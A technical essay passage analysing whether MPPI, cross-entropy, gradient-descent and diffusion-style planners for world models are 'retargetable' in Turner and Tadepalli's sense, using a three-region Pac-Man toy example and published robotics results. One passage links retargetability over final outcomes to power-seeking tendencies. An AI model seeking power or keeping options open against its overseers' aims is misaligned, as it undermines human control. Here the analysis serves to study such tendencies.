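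Even so, descent doesn't establish any of the conditions for retargetability. The mean may settle where the smoothed cost is flat but the outcome is poor, as it does at 0 in the tied case. To show that permuting the utilities redirects the planner, we also need to show that the planner ends up near the best plan.

Fazlyab and colleagues simulated a car driving through a cluttered area and compared planners that made 1, 5 or 10 updates with 1,024 samples each. The cost of the chosen route fell from 26.14 to 23.98 and then 23.85, while the running time rose from 16.8 to 34.4 and then 47.8 seconds. These figures are averages over only three random seeds. They show that a planner that makes a single update can miss a better route, but they don't measure how often the extra updates changed which outcome the planner reached.

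### Finding the best plan from far away

Fiedler and Borghi prove the missing step for a broad class of objectives. They build on earlier work that equates the exact MPPI update with "consensus hopping", a limiting case of consensus-based optimization. In this family of methods, a swarm of candidate solutions searches for the lowest cost.

Their main assumption is that there is a single best plan $a^*$ and that, for every distance $\epsilon > 0$, all plans at least that far from $a^*$ cost more than the minimum by at least some fixed positive amount. The cost also can't jump upwards right next to $a^*$, but elsewhere it can have jumps, kinks and many local minima.

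The first theorem applies to any starting region around $a^*$, however large. At every sufficiently low temperature, exact MPPI converges from anywhere in the region to a single point, and this point approaches $a^*$ as the temperature approaches zero. If the region has radius $r$, the planner gets within $\epsilon$ of $a^*$ after about $\log_2(2r/\epsilon)$ updates. Fiedler and Borghi call this semi-global convergence, because a larger starting region may require a lower temperature. They don't expect reliable convergence of this kind at high temperatures for such general objectives.

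The original three-region example doesn't meet their assumption, because every plan that leads to the cherry is equally good. We can fix this by subtracting a small penalty from each plan's value, equal to 0.01 times the plan's squared distance from 3 for cherry plans, 0 for ghost plans and −3 for apple plans. Then $a=3$ is strictly the best plan when the cherry is worth the most, as are $a=0$ for the ghost and $a=-3$ for the apple.

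With this change, the theorem covers all six permutations of three different utilities. At a low enough temperature, the planner ends up close to 3, 0 or −3, depending on which outcome is best. By the more-than-half criterion, it therefore has the same $n$ as an ideal chooser. The theorem establishes the first condition of definition 3.5, that swapping the utilities redirects the planner. The other two conditions hold because all six permutations are allowed and each swap makes a different outcome best.

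As with the running time of a search, one temperature can be low enough for a whole orbit but not necessarily for every orbit. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Fiedler and Borghi show that it is enough for $1/T$ to exceed a threshold of the order of

$$\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}+\frac{(r+R)^2}{\Delta\,\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{m\sigma^2}+\frac{d}{\Delta}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of quantities in a plan, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the sampling noise in any direction, and $m$ measures how sharply the cost curves near the best plan. $R$ is the radius of the valley around that plan, and every plan outside the valley costs at least $\Delta$ more than the best one. Bringing the top two utilities closer together can make $\Delta$ as small as one likes, so the threshold has no upper limit across orbits.

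The formula also shows why repeated updates help. The starting distance $r$ and the accuracy $\epsilon$ appear in separate terms, so $1/T$ only needs to be large enough for the harder of the two requirements. A single update needs $1/T$ to be of the order of their product to reach the same accuracy.

### How many samples the guarantee needs

The results so far assume exact averages. For sampled updates, suppose the planner makes $K$ updates and may fail with probability $\delta$. At low enough temperatures, Fiedler and Borghi prove that the planner succeeds if each update uses at least

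$$N=\frac{12K}{\delta}\left(1+\frac{M\sigma_{\max}^2}{T}\right)^{d/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

plans, where $M$ limits how sharply the cost can rise near the best plan and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. The exponential factor comes from the difficulty of drawing a good plan when the search starts far away. At five standard deviations, it is about 270,000. The power $d/2$ makes the requirement grow very quickly with the length of the plan.

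The required number of samples is enormous even for an easy problem. Suppose a plan consists of ten numbers, its cost is its squared distance from the best plan, and the noise on each number has standard deviation 1. The planner starts at a distance of 2 from the best plan and must get within 1 of it at least half the time after two updates. Fiedler and Borghi give explicit constants for quadratic costs, which here require a temperature below about 0.0005 and about $3\times10^{20}$ samples per update. Some standard planners use 9,000 simulations per decision.

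These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but a real planner may need much smaller ones. Fiedler and Borghi say that their bounds are simple and that better ones should be possible, particularly for narrower classes of objectives. They also don't claim that the constants are easy to find for a given problem. The work is recent, and they developed the finite-sample results interactively with ChatGPT-6. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but it can't show that a particular robot's planner meets the one-half criterion.

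One of their examples shows how the spread of the samples affects the search. The cost has its global minimum at 0 and a local minimum at 3, where the cost is 1 higher. With a sampling standard deviation of 0.35, exact MPPI started at 4 settles near 3 at all three temperatures they try. With a standard deviation of 1, it moves toward the global minimum from every starting point tested.

The theorem also covers the narrow distribution, but only at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to good plans already in a sampled planner's sample, but it doesn't make the planner draw them more often. To leave the local minimum at 3, the planner has to draw a plan with a lower cost, and the nearest such plans are 4.5 standard deviations away. A single draw finds one with a probability of about 3 in a million, so the planner would need over 230,000 draws for a 50% chance of finding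 one.

### Drawing one plan instead of averaging

A planner that draws a plan from the Gibbs distribution and executes it would avoid the averaging problem. Diffusion-based planners are the main candidates. They start from a random plan and gradually remove noise to make it plausible. Fazlyab and colleagues mention work that connects MPPI to diffusion through a smoothed version of the Gibbs distribution.

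Not every diffusion-based planner draws from the Gibbs distribution. The direction in which the smoothed Gibbs density rises fastest is closely related to the direction of the MPPI update, so a planner that follows it without adding fresh noise takes steps that resemble MPPI updates and move towards a weighted average. With the right amount of added noise and enough steps, the planner can instead approximate a random draw.

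An exact draw does better than MPPI in the three-region example. At temperature 1 with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it is more likely to land on fruit than on the ghost in four of the six cases, without repeated updates. When both fruits are worth 10 and the ghost 0, it lands on fruit 99.9 per cent of the time, while exact MPPI stays at the ghost.

Drawing a plan still leaves the ghost with an advantage from having more plans. If the ghost and a fruit tie for best, the ghost gets about 98 per cent of the probability at any low temperature. Small utilities also remain a problem, as the table above shows. Changing the base distribution can reduce the advantage. A uniform distribution from −3 to 3 gives the ghost two-thirds of the plans, which is equivalent to a utility bonus of only $1.39\,T$ over either fruit. The draw would follow the Boltzmann rule of proposition A.11 only if the proposal masses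 were equal.

Suppose that in the ten-junction problem the correct sequence, one of 1,024, leads to a fruit and every other sequence leads to the ghost. An exact draw from the Gibbs distribution is more likely to reach the fruit than the ghost if the fruit's utility exceeds the ghost's by more than about seven times the temperature. With twenty junctions, the required gap is only about fourteen times the temperature, although random shooting needs about a thousand times as many draws as with ten. But a planner that approximates the Gibbs distribution by reweighting randomly drawn sequences must first draw the correct one, so it needs at least as many draws as random shooting.

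## Does gradient descent on a plan qualify?

Gradient descent on a plan does not qualify in general. It uses only how the score changes near the current plan, so it tends to stay with whatever outcome its starting plan leads to. In the three-region example, with a start at 0, it favours fruit in either four of the six cases or none, depending on the shape of the score between the regions. The list of utilities in the theorems does not include that shape.

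### How the slope reaches the first action

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, set up the problem in the standard way. The world model predicts each state from the one before, $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$, and the score $u$ depends on the final state $s_T$. Each update moves every action uphill in proportion to the slope of the score, with a step size of $\eta$:

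$$a_t\;\leftarrow\;a_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_t}$$

(Climbing a utility is the same as descending a cost.) An early action affects the score only through the states that follow it, so by the chain rule its slope is a product with one factor for each later step:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_t}=\frac{\partial u}{\partial s_T}\;J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2}\cdots J_{t+1}\;\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t},\qquad J_k=\frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial s_k}$$

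Long products tend to become very large or very small. Suppose the state is a single number, and each step multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds the action. In a plan of 50 steps with $\lambda=1.1$, the first action changes the final state about 107 times as much as the last action does. With $\lambda=0.9$, it changes the final state only about 1/175 as much.

The main problem arises when one system contains both growing and shrinking quantities. Psenka and colleagues prove that, for linear dynamics with a growing quantity that the actions can influence, the curvature of the planning cost grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The step size must shrink accordingly to keep the search from overshooting. Suppose a robot has one quantity with $\lambda=1.1$ and another with $\lambda=0.9$, each with its own action, and the cost is the squared distance from the goal after 50 steps. The curvature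 is about 131,000 in the first direction and 10.5 in the second. If the step size is one divided by the larger curvature, the planner needs about 8,600 updates to halve the remaining error in the second quantity. A planner with a few hundred updates cannot practically reach outcomes that depend on that quantity, whatever their utility.

The same product controls how far a model error spreads. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, show that a small error in one predicted state is multiplied by every factor $J$ between that state and a later one. Their model predicts a whole stretch of future states at once, without feeding each prediction back in, so errors don't spread this way within the stretch.

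### Which relabellings it respects

Gradient descent isn't EU-determined, because its result can differ between two problems with the same outcomes and utilities if their slopes at the starting plan differ.

It does have a symmetry, though. Let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection of the space of plans, and move every plan $a$ to $Qa$ along with its score. The new score is $v(b)=u(Q^\top b)$, and its gradient at $Qa$ is $Q\nabla u(a)$, so

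$$Qa+\eta\nabla v(Qa)=Q\big(a+\eta\nabla u(a)\big)$$

The search follows the same path as before, only rotated or reflected. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives this argument for rotations, and *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms* (2024) covers shifts and all orthogonal transformations, which include reflections.

The argument applies each symmetry to the starting plan too. If a planner always starts from the same plan, the argument can therefore use only symmetries that leave that plan unchanged. None of these can reassign the starting plan's outcome to a different region, because the plan stays in the same region. In the three-region example, the starting plan leads to the ghost. Reflection around 0 swaps the apple with the cherry, which doesn't help the proof, and no symmetry on the list swaps the ghost with a fruit.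 The same holds whenever the starting plan leads to an outcome in A.

Many planners use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides the slope for each action by a running estimate of that slope's usual size. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* uses Adam throughout. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam respects permutations but not rotations. These permutations reorder the numbers in the vector being optimized, for example by exchanging the first and second actions. The theorems require a symmetry under permutations of outcomes, which this result doesn't supply either.

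*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the difference on a problem outside planning. Over 40 steps, plain gradient descent followed the transformed path to within rounding error under every rotation tested. Adam matched the path that closely when the transformation only reordered the coordinates and flipped their signs, but its relative error reached 0.91 under general rotations.

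### The three regions again

In the original example, the score is flat inside each region and jumps at −2 and 2. The slope at 0 is exactly zero under all six permutations, so the plan never moves and Pac-Man always meets the ghost. The planner behaves just like the chooser that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", their standard example of a procedure that is not retargetable. (If the search started at 3, it would always get the cherry, and would satisfy definition 3.2 just as trivially.)

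A neural network rarely produces perfectly sharp jumps, so suppose instead that the score changes gradually. Write $g$, $c$ and $p$ for the utilities of the ghost, cherry and apple, and let the score be

$$u(a)=g+(c-g)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{a-2}{w}\right)+(p-g)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{-a-2}{w}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number $w$ sets the width of the ramps between regions. The outcome still changes at −2 and 2. Only the score is smoother.

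At the starting plan, the ghost's utility cancels out of the slope, which is $c-p$ times a factor that depends on $w$. So the plan always moves towards the better fruit at first, even when the ghost is the best outcome. With $w=1$, a ghost worth 10, a cherry worth 5 and an apple worth 0, it stops at about 0.46, where the score peaks, and stays with the ghost. In the four cases where a fruit is best, the score rises all the way into that fruit's region. The table uses a step size of 0.1:

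| Score between the regions | Slope at 0 when the ghost is worst | Cases favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Ramps of width 1 | 0.52 | 4 of 6 within 20 updates |
| Ramps of width 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0 of 6 after 1,000 updates, 4 of 6 after 8 million |
| Ramps of width 1, with a dip on each side | 0.52 | 0 of 6 |

With ramps of width 1, gradient descent satisfies definition 3.5 with $n=2$ on this orbit, using a single starting plan and no randomness. When the top two utilities are very close, its errors favour the larger set. For example, if the utilities are 10, 9.98 and 0, the ramps remove any narrow lead the ghost has, and the planner gets fruit in all six cases.

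With ramps of width 0.1, a fruit is still uphill from 0, but the slope is only about one ten-millionth, so 1,000 updates of plain gradient descent move the plan by about 0.00001. This obstacle is partly specific to plain gradient descent. Adam divides by the size of the slope, so a tiny slope still produces a step of ordinary size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual settings, Adam reaches the better fruit in fewer than 30 updates and favours fruit in four of the six cases. But it also adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the divisor. If the width is 0.05, the slope is far below that constant, and each update moves the plan by only about four billionths.

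In the last row, the score has two narrow dips, each 2 points deep, at −1 and 1, like rough ground that takes energy to cross. The plan moves towards the better fruit and stops at the edge of the dip, at about 0.4. Adam would not help, because the slope there points back. The dips belong to the route, not to an outcome, so permuting the utilities does not move them, and they keep the planner in A in all six cases. Multiplying every utility by five would make the ramps steep enough to carry the plan across, so, as with MPPI, the result depends on the scale of the utilities.

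Barriers like this occur in the problems researchers use. Psenka and colleagues plot the distance to the goal along a successful plan in Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a block into position. They find that successful plans often have to move away from the goal first, so a planner that only ever reduces the distance gets stuck.

### Starting again from somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to run the search from several random starting plans and keep the best result. This is again a best-of-$k$ rule, but its candidates are local optima. The chance that a run reaches a given optimum is the share of starting plans in its basin of attraction, which takes the place of the proposal mass in random shooting.

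With jumps between the regions, no starting plan moves, so restarts from a standard normal distribution amount to random shooting and the planner needs 31 of them. Restarts work much better in the version with dips. When the cherry is best and the ghost second, every start above about 0.96 moves outwards into the cherry region. These starts make up 16.8 per cent of the distribution, whereas only 2.275 per cent of plans lead to the cherry without optimization. Four restarts are enough to find the cherry more than half the time, and the planner then favours fruit in four of the six cases. But each restart needs many updates, so four restarts may well take more computation than simulating 31 plans.

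Gradient descent loses this gain if each part of a plan has its own bad local optimum. Suppose that at each of ten junctions, a turn to either side is a local optimum, and a random start is equally likely to converge to either one. Then 1 in 1,024 starts converges to the fully correct plan, and the planner needs 710 restarts for a 50% chance of finding it. Random shooting needs the same number of draws.

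Random shooting's simple formula for the average over an orbit doesn't carry over to gradient descent. The formula relied on the set of drawn outcomes staying the same when the utilities were permuted, but permuting the utilities can change the basins. With the dips in place, gradient descent from −1.5 reaches the apple when the apple is worth 5 and the ghost 0, but ends at the ghost when those values are swapped. To count the cases, we have to find the basins separately for each permutation.

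In the maze tests by Liu and colleagues, three runs from different starting plans together solved more tasks than any single run, so restarts matter in practice.

### Noise and smoothing

Another remedy is to add a little random noise to the plan at every update. If the noise has the right size for the step, this is called Langevin dynamics, and after a long time the plan follows a Gibbs distribution with density proportional to $e^{u(a)/T}$. Unlike the distribution behind MPPI, which includes a normal distribution that favours plans near the start, this one weights all plans in the allowed range equally before accounting for their utilities.

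This remedy comes closest to restoring the symmetry condition itself. If plans range from −6 to 6, which makes the three regions equally wide, and the ramps are narrow, then in the long run the planner follows the Boltzmann rule of proposition A.11 almost exactly. With a narrower range, such as −3 to 3, the symmetry fails again.

The noise also moves the plan out of regions where the score is nearly flat. With ramps of width 0.1, a temperature of 1 and a step size of 0.001, the plan moves from the ghost to a better cherry in a few thousand updates. Crossing a deep dip in the score takes much longer, because the expected time grows exponentially with the depth divided by the temperature. If the score jumps instead of ramping, the slopes are all zero, so the plan moves at random regardless of the utilities. On the range from −3 to 3, it then favours the ghost in all six cases.

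Psenka and colleagues' planner adds noise to predicted states but not to actions, and they point out that the result is no longer a Gibbs distribution. The measured benefit of the noise is also modest. On 40-step Push-T plans, 54.8 per cent succeeded without noise, 59.0 per cent with moderate noise and 50.6 per cent with twice as much. If they ran 500 trials per setting, as in their main tests, the gain from moderate noise could easily be due to chance.

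Smoothing replaces a plan's score with the average score of nearby plans. This can restore the first condition of definition 3.5, that swapping two utilities redirects the planner, because the average at 0 includes some plans that reach a fruit. If we average the original score, including its jumps, over a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the slope at 0 becomes $0.054\,(c-p)$. Gradient descent on this average reaches the better fruit in four of the six cases, and the averaging also erases the dips. Smoothing doesn't restore the symmetry, because the ghost still surrounds the starting plan.

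Psenka and colleagues show that averaging the slopes at randomly shifted points gives the slope of the smoothed score, but their proof assumes that the score has no jumps. In the original example, all of those slopes are zero, so their average is zero too. The planner has to average scores instead, as MPPI does. Fazlyab and colleagues showed this by deriving MPPI as descent on a smoothed objective.

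*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* smooths the world model instead of the score. It offers two explanations for failures of gradient-based planning: the search might lead the model into states absent from its training data, where its predictions are poor, or the score might have too many flat regions and bad local optima. To test the first, the researchers ran the planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the recorded results. This barely changed the shape of the score. They then retrained the model on examples altered slightly in whatever direction most increased its prediction error. On Push-T, this removed many local optima and widened the basin around the best plan.

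The result supports the second explanation. It also suggests a remedy that could still work under permutation, because it changes the model rather than the objective. But finding a wide basin around one goal does not prove that the basins would be wide under most permutations.

In a maze task from the same experiments, gradient descent steadily improved the predicted result but hardly reduced the true distance to the goal. The theorems concern the outcomes a procedure actually brings about. If a plan near 0.5 leads to the ghost but the model can be made to predict whichever outcome is best, the planner is perfectly retargetable according to the model's predictions but meets the ghost in all six cases.

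### Starting from a better plan

Hybrid planners use another method for the broad search and gradient descent for the final adjustments. Feng and colleagues first run CEM, then refine its plan by gradient descent within a small region around it. They score the original CEM plan and every intermediate version, and keep the best.

This last detail is enough to preserve a guarantee. If CEM finds the strictly best outcome more than half the time under every permutation, the hybrid does too, because the model would give a plan with any other outcome a lower score. This assumes that the model predicts outcomes correctly and that the score depends only on the outcome. By the more-than-half criterion, the hybrid then has the same $n$ as an ideal chooser, provided that A and B together contain every outcome. But if CEM has settled on the ghost, refinement close to that plan will seldom find a fruit.

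*Dream-MPC* (2026) takes its starting plans from a policy network, a neural network that proposes an action for each state. Whether such a planner qualifies depends on whether we count training the policy as part of the procedure. If engineers retrain the policy whenever they change the objective, the starting plans change with the utilities, and the training becomes part of what has to be retargetable. If they keep the old policy, its proposals still lead towards the old goal, which has the same advantage as the ghost at 0.

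*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* uses another trained network to change the plan. This network receives the predicted value and its gradient but does not have to follow the gradient, so it could in principle learn to cross a dip in predicted value. The symmetries above do not automatically apply to it, and only tests across many permuted objectives could show whether it is retargetable.

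### Letting the predicted states move

Psenka and colleagues adjust the predicted states as well as the actions. At first, a state doesn't have to follow from the one before it. The objective penalizes each mismatch, and gradient descent reduces these penalties, so the long product of factors $J$ disappears. For linear dynamics, they prove that the curvature of the combined penalty stays below a fixed limit however long the plan is.

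In the example with two quantities, this limit is about 19. With a step size of one divided by the limit, halving the remaining mismatch takes at most seven updates, compared with up to 8,600 before. So the method can recover outcomes that gradient descent missed only because the plan was long. It doesn't help in the three-region example, where a plan has only one action and therefore no intermediate states to adjust.

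The planner also changes the starting point, setting the actions to zero but placing the states near a straight line from the current state to the goal, with some noise. When an engineer chooses a new goal, these initial states move with it, as the symmetry condition would require. A planner that always starts from the same action sequence lacks this property.

However, the states can settle into an arrangement that no sequence of actions could produce, such as a straight line through a wall. With models that work from images, a tiny change to a state can also make the model predict the goal one step later, even from far away. Psenka and colleagues therefore ignore the slopes with respect to the states that go into the model. They also prove that no smooth penalty without these slopes can have exactly the physically consistent plans as its minima. To compensate, their planner makes 25 updates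 by ordinary gradient descent through the whole simulated future after every 100 of the new kind. Without the ordinary updates, its success rate on Push-T plans of 40 steps falls from 59 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

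## What changes when only the first action is executed and the plan is remade?

When a planner replans after every action, the relevant outcome is where the whole series of choices leads. Every plan can end in the larger set even though the agent never reaches it. Planners also tend to carry over information that permuting the objective doesn't change, such as the previous plan or tendencies learned from recorded behaviour. In the three-region example, carrying over an old plan is enough to turn a four-to-two majority for fruit into a three-to-three tie.

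### The plan and the path

The theorems concern a procedure that chooses once. Most robot planners instead use receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. They observe the current state, search for a good action sequence of a fixed length, execute the first action or the first few, then repeat. The planner in *PRISM* (2026) does this at every control step, because a robot that carried out a whole plan without observing again could not correct for errors in its model or for objects that move.

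*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how much replanning helps on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. With five-step plans, a planner that saw only the first observation and then continued from its own predictions succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. When it executed one step at a time and looked at the real result, it succeeded in 30 per cent. With thirty-step plans, the success rate rose more, from 36 to 52 per cent.

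With replanning, "outcome" could mean where the current plan ends or where the agent's actual path ends, and these can differ. Suppose Pac-Man starts in a corridor, with a cherry room two steps to his left and an apple room two steps to his right. The game lasts 100 steps. Set A is ending the game in the corridor, and set B is ending it in either room. Pac-Man makes five-step plans and scores each by the utility of the place where it ends. His search is perfect, so his plans end in a room in four of the six permutations.

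But to reach a room in five steps, he doesn't have to move until the fourth. If he breaks ties in favour of waiting, his first action is always to wait. He then replans from the same situation and waits again. He is still in the corridor after 100 steps under all six permutations.

Turner and Tadepalli define the outcome by the path actually taken. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, it is the screen the player sees after a thousand steps. By that standard, Pac-Man isn't retargetable, although his search algorithm would be if he carried out its plans in full.

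Small design choices prevent this particular failure. Zhao and colleagues' planner executes all 15 actions of a plan before making a new one. Crosby and colleagues' planner executes only the start of each plan, but it adds up the scores of all the predicted states, so a plan that delays progress scores worse.

### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

A planner that replans after every action is in effect choosing one action at a time. Turner and Tadepalli explain why judging its tendencies by counting actions can give the opposite answer from considering later outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless the first action is "down". If rewards are assigned to the actions themselves, a procedure that picks the action with the highest reward dies in 96 of the 120 permutations of rewards among the actions. If rewards are instead assigned to what happens later, staying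 alive is optimal under most reward functions, so "down" is too.

Both procedures are retargetable, one over actions and the other over final outcomes. Only retargetability over final outcomes supports an interpretation as power-seeking, because that interpretation requires that an agent can reach the larger set of outcomes only by keeping its options open. We can't tell what a player will be able to do later from the number of buttons they can press now. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases that seem less concerning, and add that it is less useful in practice.

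The planners discussed here score predicted states, so permuting the objective redirects them, but only between outcomes reachable within a single plan.

### Options beyond the end of the plan

Suppose Pac-Man is at a fork and has to go left or right. On the left are three rooms whose doors lock behind him. On the right is a long corridor that leads to a thousand fruit rooms. His plans are just long enough to end in one of the three rooms or halfway down the corridor, and a plan's score is the utility of the place where it ends. The three rooms, the halfway point and the thousand fruit rooms make 1,004 places, each with a different utility.

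Over the whole game, the best place is on the right in 1,001 of every 1,004 permutations. But the planner compares only the four places it can reach within one plan, so it goes left in three-quarters of the permutations, and the locked door prevents it from correcting the choice later. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because no plan's score includes the utilities of the fruit rooms.

Many robot planners score a plan by its distance from a goal, which gives some information about more distant goals, though often poor information. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their world model with the simulator, so every prediction was correct, and kept the plans at five steps. Success fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps ahead to 41 per cent for those twenty steps ahead. As in Push-T, a good route may first lead away from the target. In their tests with a learned model, making the predictor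 81 times larger did not extend the range over which the planner could rank actions reliably, but predicting further ahead did.

A planner can also account for reward beyond the end of its plan by adding a terminal value, a learned estimate of the reward that can follow the last predicted state. In the fork example, a correct estimate would give the middle of the corridor the same value as the best fruit room beyond it, and the planner would again go right in 1,001 of 1,004 permutations.

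But the estimate has to be correct for the permuted objective. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* that a value function depends on its task's reward function and so can't simply be shared between tasks. This creates a trade-off for retargetability. A planner without a terminal value follows a new objective at once but ignores whatever lies beyond its plan. Adding a terminal value lets it take distant options into account, but only after someone retrains that value for the new objective.

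A learned value may also leave options out. Crosby and colleagues, whose planner corrects an existing robot policy, train the value on 200 of that policy's attempts at each task. This value estimates how close that policy is to completing the task. If the policy would never enter the fruit rooms, those rooms add nothing to the corridor's value.

Another approach is to give the planner nearby subgoals. Zhao and colleagues train a network to propose them and sometimes replace a proposal with a similar state from the training data. For goals 150 steps away in a cube-moving task, this raised the success rate from 17.8 to 92.8 per cent. Because the subgoals come from recorded behaviour, they are likely to help less with outcomes that nobody recorded.

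### Starting from the previous plan

After executing one action, many planners shift the remaining plan forward by one step and start the next search from there, which engineers call a warm start. *PRISM* does this with both the mean and the covariance of its proposal distribution.

To see what this does in the three-region example, suppose that the previous plan was $a=3$, which leads to the cherry. The planner now draws plans from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The cherry gets 84.1 per cent of the draws, the ghost 15.9 per cent and the apple about 0.00003 per cent. For random shooting, the number of cases that favour fruit changes as follows:

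| Plans drawn | Centred on 0 | Centred on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 to 14 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 15 to 30 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 31 to about 2.4 million | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| More than about 2.4 million | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With at most four draws, the planner usually doesn't find the ghost even when the ghost is best, so it favours fruit in all six cases. With five or more draws, it finds the ghost more than half the time, so it favours the ghost in the two cases where the ghost is best. It also favours the ghost when the apple is best and the ghost second, because it almost never draws an apple plan. The two-to-one tendency returns only when the planner draws enough plans to find the apple.

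The cross-entropy method has the same difficulty. If it starts from 3 and keeps the top 10 per cent of a very large sample, it moves to the ghost after one refit, whether the ghost is best or second to the apple. Its distribution then narrows around the ghost, so it stays at three cases out of six even with more samples.

The previous plan acts as a second input to the planner. If it was a plan for reaching the cherry, it remains one after the utilities of the ghost and the cherry are swapped. This matters most when the objective changes while the robot is running. In *LEMCA* (2026), a robot switches between modes that each have their own planner settings, but it still refines the previous plan when it enters a new mode.

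If the objective has been the same from the start, the previous plan was chosen under that objective, so warm starts can help. Suppose the planner starts from 0, draws four plans at a time, and replaces its current plan only when it finds a better one. As long as Pac-Man can still reach all three outcomes, eight rounds of replanning amount to 32 draws. Random shooting needs 31 draws to favour fruit in four of the six cases, while a single search with four draws favours it in none.

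Resetting the search removes the influence of earlier plans. The version of CEM in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) resets its mean to zero each time it replans. But zero is still a starting plan that the permutation does not change, and it favours the ghost in the three-region example.

*Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025) describes the amount of noise added to the old plan as a trade-off between consistency and exploration. In the three-region example, tripling the standard deviation of the noise around 3 reduces the number of draws needed for the two-to-one tendency from about 2.4 million to 15.

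Some planners deliberately keep their previous choice even when they have found a better one. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, study a vehicle that has to pass each obstacle on the left or the right. They note that a warm start implicitly decides which way to go, so their reference planner instead finds the best route for every combination of sides. To avoid constant switching, it then keeps the previous combination unless its cost exceeds that of the best one by more than 20 per cent of the average of the two costs, or by more than 0.2 if that average is below 1.

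When the three outcomes cost 10, 11 and 20 in some order, this rule makes the count depend on the previous plan. If that plan led to the ghost, the planner keeps it in the four of six cases where the ghost costs 10 or 11. If it led to the cherry, the planner ends up with fruit in five of the six. An exhaustive search therefore doesn't guarantee the tendency if the planner then favors its previous plan.

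### Proposals learned from behaviour

A generic bell curve covers long plans poorly, so many recent systems learn where to search. *HaM-World* (2026) trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and starts CEM from the actions it suggests. In *SAGE*, Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026) use recorded trajectories to train generators for both subgoals and action sequences. On Push-T, with goals 150 steps away, the combination raised success from 4.7 to 64.7 per cent. In their account, the proposals determine which candidate plans the world model evaluates.

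Such a proposal favours outcomes like those in its training data, so whether it helps or hinders set B depends on the data. If Pac-Man learned from players who always went for the cherry, his proposals might be centred on 3, with the results in the table above. If he learned from players who ran into ghosts, his proposals would favour the ghost even more than before. The learned starting plans in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) likewise tended to select a path that matched prior experience, which the optimizer then refined.

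Systems differ in how strongly the data constrain the search. *PILOT* (2026) uses a policy's suggestion only as the first mean for CEM, so the search can move away from it. In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026), the planner adds new samples from a learned proposal at every round, so the learned behaviours remain available throughout the search.

Crosby and colleagues keep the search closer to familiar behaviour. In one of their setups, a plan has 60 numbers apart from the gripper commands, but the planner varies it in only the 13 directions that account for most of the variation in the recorded actions. It copies the gripper commands from the existing policy. Planning this way raised the policy's success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent on a set of ten tasks. But if an outcome requires the robot to open its gripper when the policy would close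 it, that outcome has a proposal mass of zero, so the planner cannot find it however many samples it draws.

Alrasheed and colleagues observed this kind of limit when they let a policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used a world model to choose among them. Success rose from 65 to 77 per cent on the main tasks, and from 25 to 49 per cent on variants of familiar ones. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. If most permuted objectives require behaviour this unfamiliar, a planner that relies on such proposals will fail on most of the orbit.

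Some learned proposals do depend on the objective. The generator in *SAGE* takes the goal as an input, so its suggestions change with the goal, as do the initial states in Psenka and colleagues' planner. But the generator's suggestions are probably useful only for goals similar to those in its training data.

### Permuting the history as well

Lemma B.10 of Turner and Tadepalli requires the swaps to leave the set of available options and any other extra input unchanged. A previous plan that leads to the cherry does not meet this requirement, nor does a policy trained to reach the cherry or a terminal value trained to prefer it.

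The proof would work again if these inputs were permuted together with the objective. For random shooting, this means permuting the proposal masses. If the cherry had 84.1 per cent of the draws and the ghost 15.9, swapping their utilities would also have to swap these shares. The planner would then satisfy the symmetry condition and have the two-to-one tendency for any number of draws.

Moving the centre of the proposal from 3 to 1 nearly makes this swap. Swapping the ghost with the apple is much harder because the ghost lies between the two fruits. The planner would need a bell curve with a standard deviation of more than three million. With a learned policy or value, an engineer would have to retrain it on data in which the two outcomes were swapped.

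Even then, the theorem would imply only that most combinations of an objective and a matching history favour the larger set. It wouldn't cover the case where an engineer gives a new objective to a robot that keeps its old plan and training.

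## How often do real planners reach whatever goal they are given?

In simulated tasks, the cross-entropy method (CEM) usually reaches a goal about 30 steps away more than half the time. When the goal is 100 or more steps away, CEM without help can fail more than four times out of five. Gradient descent is much less predictable, with published success rates from 0 to 96 per cent on one task in which an agent moves between two rooms.

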